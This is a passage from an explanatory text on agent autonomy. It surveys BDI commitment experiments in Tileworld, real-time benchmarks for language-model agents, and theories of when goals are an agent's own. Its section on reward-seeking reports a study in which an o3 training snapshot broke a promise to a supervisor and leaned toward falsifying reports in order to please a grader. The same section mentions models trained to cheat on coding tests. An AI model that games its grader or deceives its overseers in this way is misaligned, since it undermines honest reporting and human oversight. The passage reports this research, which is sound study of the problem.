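4. Choose among the options and commit to the chosen ones as intentions. If the current plan no longer suits them, make a new plan.
5. Carry out the next action in the plan and return to step 1.

Suppose the mail assistant intends to hold the meeting on Thursday and plans to book a room, write an agenda and send the invitations. After it books the room, the guest's message arrives, and in step 1 the assistant comes to believe that the guest is away on Thursday. If it decides to reconsider, it may find that it could move the meeting to Friday, hold it without the guest or give it up. It commits to Friday, finds that the room is booked for the wrong day, and makes a new plan. If it decides not to reconsider, it goes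 on to write the agenda, and its new belief has no effect yet, because in this version of the loop the agent checks whether its plan is still sound only when it reconsiders.

Intentions make an agent "goal-driven rather than event-driven", as Schut and Wooldridge put it, and so allow it to pursue long-term goals. But an agent that never reconsiders its intentions will pursue a goal after it has become impossible or pointless, and will pass up better ones. Reconsidering also takes time, during which the world may change again, and it is worth the time only if it changes the intentions. The agent can't be sure that it will without doing it, so it has to decide whether to reconsider by guessing or by following a fixed policy. An agent that reconsiders at every opportunity is called cautious, and one that waits until it has carried out its whole plan is called bold.

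### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared these policies in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). They used Tileworld, a simulated grid that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette had built to let researchers vary one feature of an environment at a time. In the original version, an agent pushes tiles into holes and avoids obstacles while objects appear and disappear. Kinny and Georgeff removed the tiles, so their agent scored by reaching a hole before it vanished. They built the agent with the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), an early BDI system that Georgeff had helped develop. PRS stores beliefs, goals and intentions, and draws on a library of plans.

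They measured an agent's effectiveness as its score divided by the highest score it could have achieved, and averaged five games for each point on their graphs. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, how long the agent spent making a plan, and how committed it was to that plan. The cautious agent replanned after every step, another replanned after four steps, and the bold one carried out its whole plan first.

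When planning took a lot of time, the bold agent did best, because the cautious agent had to make a new plan at every step, and most of those plans would have been much like the old ones. When planning took little time, the cautious agent caught up with the bold one in fast-changing worlds, where a bold agent could easily walk all the way to a hole that was no longer there.

A bold agent can avoid that waste without replanning at every step. Kinny and Georgeff tested a bold agent that replanned as soon as its target hole vanished, and it did better than the more cautious agents at every rate of change. This makes sense because checking whether one hole still exists takes much less computation than making a plan, and the target's disappearance is the change most certain to make the plan worthless.

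In the experiment, cautious agents gained on bold ones in fast worlds only when planning took little time, and even then a bold agent that checked its target did better. The results therefore do not support the rule, often given in later accounts, that bold agents suit slow worlds and cautious agents suit fast ones.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated and extended the comparison at the University of Pittsburgh with a more complicated Tileworld. The agent now had to keep itself fueled and could stockpile tiles. It earned more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape, and it burned fuel faster the more tiles it carried. Under a strategy called filtering, the agent tended to ignore new options that conflicted with a goal it had adopted, unless they were important enough to trigger an override that the designer had defined. Pollack tested fourteen degrees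 of commitment at eleven rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 time steps for each combination.

More committed agents generally did better, but not by much. Pollack compared the most committed agent with the least committed one and found no significant difference in the slowest world, where either might succeed at everything. As the world sped up, the advantage of commitment grew, peaked and then shrank, but it never became a disadvantage. Pollack attributes this pattern to two losses that both grow as the world speeds up. Extra reasoning does more harm because there is less time to respond, and passing up a good opportunity does more harm because the agent will complete fewer tasks overall. In the fastest world both agents failed at almost everything, so their scores hardly differed.

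Schut and Wooldridge did find a case in which caution wins. They ran agents on a small grid for 15,000 time steps, with 25 trials per setting, and planning took zero, one, two or four steps. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slow worlds, but the cautious agent overtook it once the world took about 28 steps for each of the agent's. The popular rule that caution suits fast worlds therefore holds if replanning takes no time, which is rarely true outside a simulation.

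### Letting the agent decide when to reconsider

In all of these experiments, the designer fixed each agent's level of commitment. Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive agent that sets its own level, which they describe as an increase in autonomy. Their method comes from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treat deliberation as one more possible action. Its estimated value is the improvement it will probably bring to the agent's next move, minus what the agent loses by taking time to think. The agent deliberates if this value is higher than that of carrying out the next step of its plan.

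In Tileworld the method reduces to a short rule. The agent carries on towards the hole it has chosen if

distance to the chosen hole < average distance to a square on the grid ÷ estimated number of new holes

and otherwise it reconsiders. Suppose the average distance is 10 steps and the chosen hole is 4 steps away. If one new hole has probably appeared since the agent last deliberated, the right-hand side is 10 and the agent keeps walking. If four have probably appeared, the right-hand side is 2.5, and it is worth reconsidering because one of the new holes may well be nearer. The agent does not look for the new holes before making this decision. It estimates their number from the rate at which the world changes, and the experimenters supplied that rate.

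When planning took no time, the adaptive agent beat both the bold and the cautious agents, however fast the environment changed. As planning took longer, its effectiveness came close to the bold agent's, though it made far fewer moves. Schut and Wooldridge count that as a success, which is fair only if making fewer moves is a benefit.

The adaptive agent also became less committed as planning grew slower. The reason given is that more can happen during a longer planning period, so it makes sense to replan sooner. But Kinny and Georgeff found that slow planning favours boldness, and the Tileworld rule does not penalise planning time, although the general method does. That omission may be why the adaptive agent lost most of its lead.

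### Do language-model agents notice that something has changed?

A language-model agent runs in a similar loop, but in a typical coding task almost nothing changes between tool calls, so the agent can take as long as it needs to plan. In 2025 and 2026, researchers built tests in which the environment does change. Some of these tests change it during a task or between tasks but put little or no time pressure on the agent, so they mainly measure whether the agent notices the change.

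Agents often fail to notice change. *STT-Arena* (2026) tests how models use tools when places and schedules change, and one of the main failures it found was acting on an outdated state of the world. Models kept to the plan they had made before the change and repeated the same tool calls with similar arguments. One kept retrying a route that had become blocked. Others adapted by rerouting or reallocating resources, but stopped as soon as one action succeeded and never checked that the whole task was complete.

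*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tests how agents respond when a strategy that used to work stops working. Its system takes a successful run, finds an assumption the run depended on, such as a tool's location, and changes the environment to make it false. The objective stays the same, and the system checks that the task is still solvable. Agents did substantially worse on the altered tasks. They often came across evidence of the change but did not work out its cause or revise their strategy. A BDI agent can fail in the same way if it updates its beliefs in step 1 and never reconsiders.

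Sometimes an agent's beliefs do not change when its environment does. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) tests agents on exploring an environment and working out how it behaves. In 36.3% of the episodes where this could be measured, the agents gave the same assessment of the environment before and after it changed. The figure was 65.6% for GPT-6-Luna and 54.2% for Qwen3.8-27B. The agents' reports were mostly correct but incomplete, which suggests that they stopped exploring once they had a plausible explanation. An agent that has overlooked a factor affecting its environment will probably not notice when that factor changes.

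Tests of how an agent responds to change are easy to get wrong. If an appointment moves before the agent has read the calendar, for example, the agent reads only the new time, and the test doesn't measure its response to the change. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for cases where a value changes after the agent has seen it and before the agent acts on it. Before any agent runs, the framework checks that the change happens as intended, that the task is still solvable, and that the grader can tell correct behaviour from incorrect. Separate code then checks each verdict against the stored evidence.

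*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) revisits the question of bold and cautious agents by examining how long a plan a language model should commit to before each round of action when it can see only part of its environment. Long and short commitments led to similar success rates. Long ones needed fewer calls to the model but risked more failed actions when an assumption was wrong, while short ones were safer but slower. The paper recommends long commitments when the stakes are low and the environment is well understood, and short ones when the stakes are high and the environment is unfamiliar. It also reports that the models treated probabilities almost as facts, which is a problem for any policy that relies on the agent's own sense of when its plan might fail.

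### When the world does not wait for the model

The time an agent spends thinking matters little if its environment rarely changes, but it can matter a lot if events keep happening in the meantime. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tests agents on a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a cab service. Events occur whether or not the agent does anything, and the simulated clock runs while the model generates text. In one scenario, the user plans to view a property with a friend, Kaida, and the agent has to update the calendar if Kaida suggests another property or time. In another, the agent asks colleagues who is going to order the cab, and has to order one itself if nobody has answered after three minutes.

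The models were from 2025, and the best overall was GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. It completed 79.6% of the scenarios that needed only searching and 69.2% of those that needed only a long series of actions. It completed 40.4% of scenarios like the one with Kaida, slightly fewer than the 42.1% that Claude 4 Sonnet completed with extended thinking. GPT-5 completed none of the time-critical scenarios. The test's leaderboard, Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, shows a similar gap for DeepSeek's V3.1 model, which scored 31.2% on adapting to events and 1.7% on timing.

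Froger and colleagues then reran the time-critical scenarios without counting the time the models spent generating text. GPT-5's score rose from zero to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 8.1% to 26.7%. Slow thinking caused many of the failures, but GPT-5 still failed about two thirds of these scenarios when thinking took no time. When generation time counted, GPT-5 scored higher with minimal reasoning (5.2%) than with high reasoning.

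Gaia2 also has a modern version of willperceive, though the designer controls it. A notification policy determines which events appear automatically in the model's context. By default, the agent receives alerts about high-priority events and has to look up anything else with its tools. A poor policy could therefore make a capable model look unresponsive.

One group of scenarios tests the opposite danger, that irrelevant events will distract the agent. Froger and colleagues took scenarios from the other groups and added spam email, other irrelevant events and random tool failures. GPT-5 completed 35.4% of these noisy scenarios, against an average of about 48% across the five main groups. The comparison is rough because the noisy scenarios are based on only a sample of the main ones. Most of the other models scored below 20% on the noisy scenarios.

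### Thinking and reacting at the same time

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, asked whether an agent could avoid choosing between slow plans and hasty reactions. They used three games in which the agent crosses lanes of traffic (Freeway), steers a growing snake towards apples that soon vanish (Snake), or cooks with a partner who acts independently (Overcooked). Each game advances after the model has generated a fixed number of tokens, which are short pieces of text. If the model has not chosen an action by then, the game uses a default, such as carrying on in the same direction. Counting tokens instead of seconds makes the results independent of hardware, and in their measurements token count and time were almost perfectly proportional.

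They tested a reactive agent, which had to choose within each step of the game, and a planning agent, which could reason across several steps and then carry out a series of actions. All scores run from 0 to 1. The reactive agent's score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder, because it took the nearest apple without seeing that the snake would then be trapped. The planning agent's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 as time pressure increased. In one game of Snake, the snake kept moving while the agent was planning, and the agent followed its outdated plan into a wall. The planning agent was bold, but it lacked the check that had made boldness work in Tileworld.

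Their own design, AgileThinker, runs two language models in parallel. One plans continuously, and the other chooses an action before each step ends, using the latest observation and whatever the planner has written so far. It resembles Brooks's layers in that the fast part never stops working, but the fast part can also read the slow part's unfinished reasoning. As the games became harder, its score fell from 0.88 to 0.50, and as time grew short it fell from 0.90 to 0.58, so it held up much better than either of the others. A further experiment used actual time, with one step every six minutes:

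| Game | AgileThinker | Reactive agent | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Freeway | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Snake | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The models needed six minutes per step, which is very slow for a game, because they generated about 8,000 tokens each time. Wen and colleagues also tried simpler remedies. Cutting off a reasoning model's thinking when time ran out worked badly, because the model usually had no action ready. They also had a model write a program to choose the actions, so that the agent prepared its reactions in advance. This helped in Freeway, where a simple algorithm is enough, but in the other two games it did worse than having the model choose the actions directly.

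### How well do newer models keep up?

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 30 web tasks and 20 games, all with time limits. In one web task, the agent has to win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600. When the clock ran while the models worked, the best success rate was 44%. GPT-6 Astra was the most reliable, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only 36% of the tasks.

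Tang and colleagues also tested six of the models with the environment paused while each model was thinking. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of the tasks with the clock paused, but only 14% and 24% with it running. Slow servers might account for part of that gap, so they added a third clock that advances one simulated second for every 64 tokens, regardless of server speed. With that clock, the two models completed 30% and 34%. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from how much the models think before acting.

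More reasoning helped all six models when the clock was paused, but when it was running, the effect depended on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 16% to 8% when it reasoned harder, while Kimi-K3 rose from 24% to 36% on the token clock. Speed alone was not enough, since Jev 1.13 usually answered in under a second but succeeded in all three attempts on only 8% of tasks.

In the games, the 27 human participants succeeded 72.0% of the time and the best agent 31.7%. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. But GPT-6 Astra completed 52.2% of the web tasks and people only 7.3%, probably because people needed time to understand unfamiliar instructions. An agent may therefore be too slow for a game but faster than people at a task that is mostly reading.

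Tang and colleagues had a model review the 2,326 failed runs and assign each a main cause. It attributed 19.0% of the failures to thinking too long, 13.0% to misjudging whether to act or wait, 9.0% to failing to keep track of a change, and most of the rest to unfinished runs or mistakes in operating the interface. In the board game Gomoku, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had ten seconds to move, but it kept rechecking coordinates and took 12.5. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly closed bookings for two cancelled cruises, but an update then reopened one of them. The next screen plainly showed 14 places for sale, yet the model waited ten seconds and moved on. Its goal had not changed and it had the information it needed, but it did not return to a job it had already finished.

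Developers can train models for these conditions. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* that models normally learn in environments that wait for them, so they never have a reason to learn when to hurry. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on Snake and on Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road. They kept the game moving while the model reasoned, and added new observations to its context during its reasoning instead of only after it had acted. They also started the game slowly and sped it up during training.

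The second of these changes addresses a weakness of the BDI loop, in which the agent takes in percepts only in step 1 and may then deliberate about a world that has already changed. The table shows the reward in Snake as Schneider and colleagues added the changes one at a time. The token count is how much the model could generate before the game moved on, so fewer tokens mean more time pressure.

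| Training | 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| The game keeps moving | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| New observations arrive during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| The game speeds up during training | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Seeing new observations while reasoning helped the model a great deal when it had 200 tokens per step, but much less when it had 100 or 50, presumably because it then did little reasoning that the observations could correct. In the same tests, AgileThinker ran on a version of the small model trained only in games that paused while it reasoned. It did poorly even under mild time pressure, so adding a fast thread does not make up for a lack of training under time pressure. The trained model did less well on a version of Snake that it had not seen in training, earning 0.60 with 50 tokens per step, compared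 with 0.85 on the versions it had trained on.

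## When do goals count as the agent's own?

The mail assistant works unattended, refuses some orders and may cope with a guest's change of plan, but the employee and the firm supplied all its goals. A human clerk also spends most of the day on the employer's goals, yet nobody doubts that the clerk has goals of their own. Two papers from the 1990s give opposing explanations of the difference. For Luck and d'Inverno, a goal is the agent's own if the agent generated it from its motivations. Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991), in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, hold that the agent must be able to choose among several goals, wherever those goals came from.

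### Objects, agents and autonomous agents

Luck and d'Inverno define an object as anything that has attributes and is capable of actions. A coffee cup is white, stable and made of china, and it can hold liquid or support things. An object becomes an agent when it serves a goal, and an agent is autonomous if it also has motivations. In plain notation, where ∅ is the empty set:

Object = attributes + actions it is capable of

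Agent = Object + goals, where goals ≠ ∅

Autonomous agent = Agent + motivations, where motivations ≠ ∅

A cup counts as an agent while it holds somebody's coffee or keeps a pile of papers in place. When it serves nobody, it is only an object. Its status can depend on the observer, since a waiter who sees a half-full cup has to judge whether it is still storing a customer's tea. The goal belongs to the customer, not the cup. Most programs likewise satisfy goals that their programmers chose. The programmers are autonomous, because they weigh cost, effort and ease of use and can change what the program is for.

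Motivations lead an agent to generate goals and affect how it satisfies them. Greed, for example, doesn't describe a particular state of the world that an agent could achieve, but it may lead the agent to generate the goal of robbing a bank if its other motivations permit. The greed is a reason for the robbery, while the goal specifies what the agent has to do. A greedy agent that is also afraid of prison might instead generate the goal of asking for a raise.

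Luck and d'Inverno also describe a robot on a car production line with three motivations: achievement (fitting tyres to cars), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). It normally generates goals about tyres. If its battery runs low, it may replace them with the goal of recharging, and if it is about to overheat, it may generate the goal of pausing. They count such a robot as autonomous because nobody imposes these goals on it from one moment to the next.

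### The regress argument

Luck and d'Inverno use motivations to explain where goals originate. The cup gets its goal from the person drinking the coffee. That person may be drinking it to stay awake and finish a report for a manager, who wants the report because a director asked for it. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end. Some agents must therefore generate their own goals, which they do from their motivations.

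The argument shows that the chain must stop somewhere, but not where. For the tyre robot, it could run on to the designer, who wanted tyres on cars. It need not even stop at an agent, since animals get their hunger from natural selection, which has no goals. Showing that the chain stops at the robot requires a way to tell a real motivation from a goal that somebody else put there.

The proposed test is that goals derive from something else and motivations do not. But the robot's "achievement" comes very close to being a goal, since a car with its tyres on is a describable state of affairs. Luck and d'Inverno concede in a footnote to *A Conceptual Framework for Agent Definition and Development*, a longer version of the theory, that the line depends on how one models the environment. "Having more money than anyone else" is a goal if the model can represent it as an attribute, and a motivation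 otherwise. They keep the distinction because it is natural and because goal adoption would otherwise have no stopping point. The concession is awkward for people who hold that a system either has autonomy or lacks it, because a modeller could then remove a system's autonomy by adding an attribute to the model.

### Choosing among goals that already exist

Covrigaru and Lindsay observe that people are much readier to credit a dog with a mind of its own than a chess computer, even though the computer beats almost everyone at chess and the dog cannot play at all. Unpredictability doesn't explain the difference, because on the scientific view that they adopt, dogs, people and computers are all deterministic. The computer has a goal, which is to win, but they conclude that it lacks the right kind of goal.

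They take their definition of a goal from Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI. A goal consists of the system's current state and a set of final states that does not include the current one. They then sort goals in five ways and ask which distinctions matter to autonomy.

| Distinction | What it asks | What autonomy requires |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in or acquired | Did the system have the goal when it started running? | Either will do |
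| Endogenous or exogenous | Did the system create the goal, or did it arrive ready-made from outside? | Either will do |
| Single or multiple | Does the system have more than one goal? | Multiple |
| Subgoal or top-level | Does the goal exist only to serve another goal? | Top-level |
| Achievable or homeostatic | Does the goal end when the system reaches it, or does the system have to keep it satisfied? | Some homeostatic |

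The first two rows concern where a goal came from, and Covrigaru and Lindsay dismiss both. The Unix operating system acquires a goal whenever a user starts a process, but most people would agree that Unix is not autonomous. A mechanism that picked goals at random from a preset range would create them internally, but Covrigaru and Lindsay don't think that would make it autonomous either.

They also argue that no deterministic system can have a truly new goal. When a goal appears in a running system, either something outside supplied it or the system built it as a subgoal while working on a goal it already had. If autonomy required new goals, neither machines nor people would be autonomous, so they conclude that an agent's own goals need not be new. Someone who chooses between watching television at home and going to the cinema decides autonomously, even if both options existed beforehand.

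The choice has to be among top-level goals, because every problem solver chooses among subgoals. A chess computer may choose between defending a bishop and attacking a rook, but it does either one only to win. It has what Covrigaru and Lindsay call a "one-track mind" and cannot choose a goal other than winning.

They explain the last distinction with two requests about dishes. A mother asks her child Mark to wash the dishes in the sink, which is an achievable goal because it ends when the dishes are clean. A butler tells a new maid to make sure there are always clean dishes in the cabinets, which is a homeostatic goal because it never ends. Each time the cabinets run short, the maid's goal produces a new goal like Mark's. A system that lasts needs some homeostatic goals to stay able to pursue its others. On this account, Mark and the maid can be autonomous even though their goals came from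 someone else's requests.

The tyre robot passes both tests for much the same reason. Its "hunger" is a homeostatic goal in Covrigaru and Lindsay's terms, and each recharge is an achievable goal that the hunger produces, just as the maid's standing order produces the goal of washing the dishes in the sink. So some motivations in one account are top-level goals in the other. Greed is harder to translate this way, because no amount of money satisfies a greedy person. The two accounts differ on whether a system is autonomous if it has only one motivation, or if it has many goals that all come from someone else.

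| System | Does it generate goals from motivations? | Can it choose among top-level goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee cup in use | No | No |
| Chess computer | No | No, because it has only one |
| Tyre robot | Yes | Yes |
| Robot whose only motivation is hunger | Yes, because one motivation is enough | No |
| Household robot that decides which of ten standing orders to carry out next | No | Yes |

### Installed motives, random goals and operating systems

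The objection that designers install an agent's motivations applies to the tyre robot, whose manufacturer decided that it should "want" tyres on cars. Luck and d'Inverno can answer that their definition does not require an agent to have chosen its motivations. People don't choose to feel hunger, but cooking dinner is still their own goal. This answer works well for the robot's hunger but less well for its achievement motive, which it has only because the manufacturer already had the corresponding goal.

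Covrigaru and Lindsay can accept the objection entirely, since they hold that every goal depends on the system's initial structure or on something outside it. The drawback is that someone else may have written every goal the agent can choose from, as with the household robot. Their ten signs of autonomy include freedom from full external control and from further programming. These two signs exclude a robot whose owner makes its decisions or keeps rewriting its code, but not one whose owner programmed it once to be obedient.

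An agent could pass a test of goal generation by producing goals at random. If a programmer added a random-number generator to the mail assistant, it might decide to sort the mail by the length of the sender's surname, a goal nobody gave it. Covrigaru and Lindsay reject such a mechanism because the goals it produces are unrelated to the system's other goals. But they don't specify how an agent has to choose among the goals it has, so a system that tossed a coin between recharging and washing up would apparently count as choosing.

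In the motivation account, the formal condition requires only that the set of motivations is not empty, so somebody could count "randomness" as a motivation. The verbal definition is stricter because a motivation must also affect how the agent pursues the goal, whereas a random number has no influence after it generates the goal. Luck and d'Inverno add that an agent's goals should serve its motivations in an essentially rational way. They class a robot that moves at random without a goal as an object, unless its movements entertain somebody, which makes it an agent for entertainment.

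Unix is a harder case for the test of choice than Covrigaru and Lindsay acknowledge. They use it to show that acquired goals are not enough, but it also seems to have the kinds of goal they do require. Its users start processes that are not subgoals of one another, and a scheduler selects which runs next. It also has a homeostatic goal, since it reclaims memory whenever too little is free. By the table of goal types, Unix looks rather autonomous.

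They would reply that these properties are only evidence of autonomy, which is a matter of degree. They call autonomy "a subjective property", meaning that it belongs to an observer's description of the system, not to the system itself. Unix may therefore have some of these properties without seeming autonomous to anyone. Luck and d'Inverno object to this looseness and offer a precise condition instead. But their distinction between goals and motivations depends on the modeller's vocabulary, so their condition also depends on a description, though less openly.

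### Where a language-model agent's goals come from

A language-model agent gets its goals in three ways. The user makes a request, such as "get the invoices to the accounts department by Friday". The developer writes standing instructions that the model reads at the start of each session, such as "never reveal client data". Before anyone uses the model, training adjusts its parameters, which may leave it with tendencies that neither the user nor the developer wrote down.

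Requests and instructions are exogenous goals, in Covrigaru and Lindsay's terms, but goals that a model learns in training don't fit neatly into their scheme. They class built-in goals as exogenous, and trained goals are built in by the time the model reaches a customer. But they also class goals that a system creates through learning as endogenous. The classification therefore depends on whether the system's life begins when training starts or when the finished product is first run. In 1991 a programmer usually wrote a system and then ran it, so there was less reason to ask when its life began.

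A language-model agent is autonomous to some degree by the test of choice. Within a task it usually has one top-level goal, the user's, and subgoals such as opening files and running tests. But the developer's standing instructions are independent of that goal, and they are like the maid's orders because the agent has to keep satisfying them. An assistant that weighs the employee's request for the client list against the rule on client data is choosing between top-level goals. The motivation test is harder to apply because it depends on whether training has left the model with a standing preference that generates goals nobody gave it.

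### A preference that grew during training

The best evidence of such a preference comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model might learn to do what users want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want.

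Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what a model believed. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared how often each used a given style:

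grader gap = rate of the style when the grader likes it and users do not − rate when users like it and the grader does not

A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader. The documents have to give the parties conflicting preferences because models tend to assume that the parties agree. When the documents described only one party's preference, the models inferred that others shared it, so a model that copied the grader's style might have been trying to please its users.

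The longer report, Højmark and colleagues' *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives results for four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader widened between the early and late snapshots, whether the opposing party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little, so training had not simply made the model more responsive to authority in general.

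The researchers then replaced code style with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish the task without the tool. After reading documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, the late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time. When the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, it did so 9% of the time. The early snapshot broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A second test, in which the model is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

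The late snapshot acquired something more like a motivation than a goal. "Do what the grader rewards" describes no particular state of the world, and it produced different goals as the model's beliefs changed, such as using one coding style or another, or keeping or breaking a promise. In another example, the user asked a late snapshot for a random odd number, but stray text mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. The goal of giving an even number did not come from the user and was not a step towards anything the user had asked for.

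The result also complicates the claim that new goals come only from outside or as subgoals. The claim still holds in its broadest form, because the grader's scores came from outside the model. But the model could acquire a tendency to please the grader without anyone first formulating that as a goal.

Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish between a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification. Both accounts of ownership depend on that difference. If approval is a means to something else, it is a subgoal on one account and not a true motivation on the other, and the experiment did not identify the agent's own goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that wanting a high reward on the current task is only one of several similar motivations that training might plausibly produce.

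The evidence has other limits. It comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and the snapshots were taken before safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that customers used. The researchers also compared the grader with only a few parties, and something they did not test, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might have had a stronger influence.

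They checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to have particular preferences. It identified the favoured party for the models trained to please the grader or the leadership, but on three of the four sets of tasks it failed for the model meant to please users. They also tested it on models that Redwood Research had separately trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. On short programming tasks, the average grader gap for one style was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 2 and 15 points.

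### Do models fully pursue the goals they are given?

Trained-in preferences might also show up as half-hearted work on the user's goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities to achieve a goal it has been given:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of its capabilities − random score)

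A score of 1 means that the model fully used its abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. A weak model can therefore score 1 on a task it performs badly. To estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities, the researchers tested each skill separately. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave noisy readings, so it helped to measure each block several times. The researchers also tested how accurately the model could estimate a block's height when that was its only job.

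Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. In a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

Everitt and colleagues suggest that training might have given models a competing aim, such as keeping answers short or finishing promptly. But they note that they measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A low score could therefore come from a model with a strong competing goal or from one that pursues nothing very consistently.

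Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found a more specific distraction when they had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and got through. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. On another grid, where a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, the agent collected it 67.3% of the time.

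Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the goal in the prompt competed with associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. Such an association is a preference in a minimal sense. It could divert the agent from the prompted goal without giving it anything to plan for, and the results don't show the agent generating the goal of collecting keys and then working out how to do it.

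The researchers also examined the model's internal activity, because an agent can be pursuing a goal even when its behaviour suggests otherwise. They trained separate classifiers to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from that activity, including its own position, the walls and the goal. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Many apparent lapses in goal-directedness were therefore probably due to errors in the model's map. The evidence is only suggestive, because editing the activity at a single layer did not change what the agent did.

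### How finely can anyone specify a goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that better measurements would settle such questions. A mouse that runs towards a piece of cheese in a maze might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. In both cases, each description fits the behaviour, and a researcher can always add another clause to the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure and reflects how well a formal model fits the system. Covrigaru and Lindsay had similarly written in 1991 that autonomy was in the eye of the beholder.

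The experiments with the grader are a partial answer. "Please the grader" and "please the user" fit the same behaviour until researchers make the two goals conflict, and then they predict different code. But this method can only distinguish goals that researchers have thought of and can make conflict. Distinguishing a model that wants the grader's approval from one that wants the tests to pass would take another experiment.

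### Letting a model choose

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing how agents choose among goals. In its game, a player picks one of six potions to brew and then guesses its ingredients in order. Some potions need two ingredients and others four, and some recipes contain clues to others. Players have 144 turns to pursue any potion they like, and the game offers no extra reward for learning more recipes. The researchers compared 175 people with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ran each model 50 times.

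People gradually explored the potions and learned to make them, and they differed a good deal from one another. Most of the models either kept repeating a single recipe once they found it or did surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model were much alike. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to answer as a university student would, brought them only slightly closer to people. The conclusions were the same when GPT-5.4 played the on-screen version that people had used.

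A model that brews the same potion a hundred times has still chosen it, and Covrigaru and Lindsay do not require an agent's choices to be varied or interesting. It is less clear that brewing a potion was a top-level goal. The experimenters supplied all six potions, and brewing any of them was a way of following the instruction to play the game, which may have been the model's only top-level goal. The human players were following the same instruction, but they could also weigh the game against other things they wanted to do.

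## How can a program generate a new goal?

Goal generation is the process by which an agent acquires a goal that nobody gave it. In the potion game, the experimenters had listed every goal a player could choose. Most programs that generate goals also choose from a list, but the program decides when it needs a new goal. A few designs can produce goals that nobody listed. These mechanisms can be useful under either account of whether the goals are truly the agent's own.

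### Motivations that select goals from a store

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models*, explain how a motivation produces a goal. Each autonomous agent has a store of known goals, such as having a full battery. A function takes the agent's motivations, its current goals and a candidate set of goals from the store. It returns a number for how much achieving that set would do for the motivations. The rule is then short:

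updated goals = current goals + the set in the store with the greatest motivational effect

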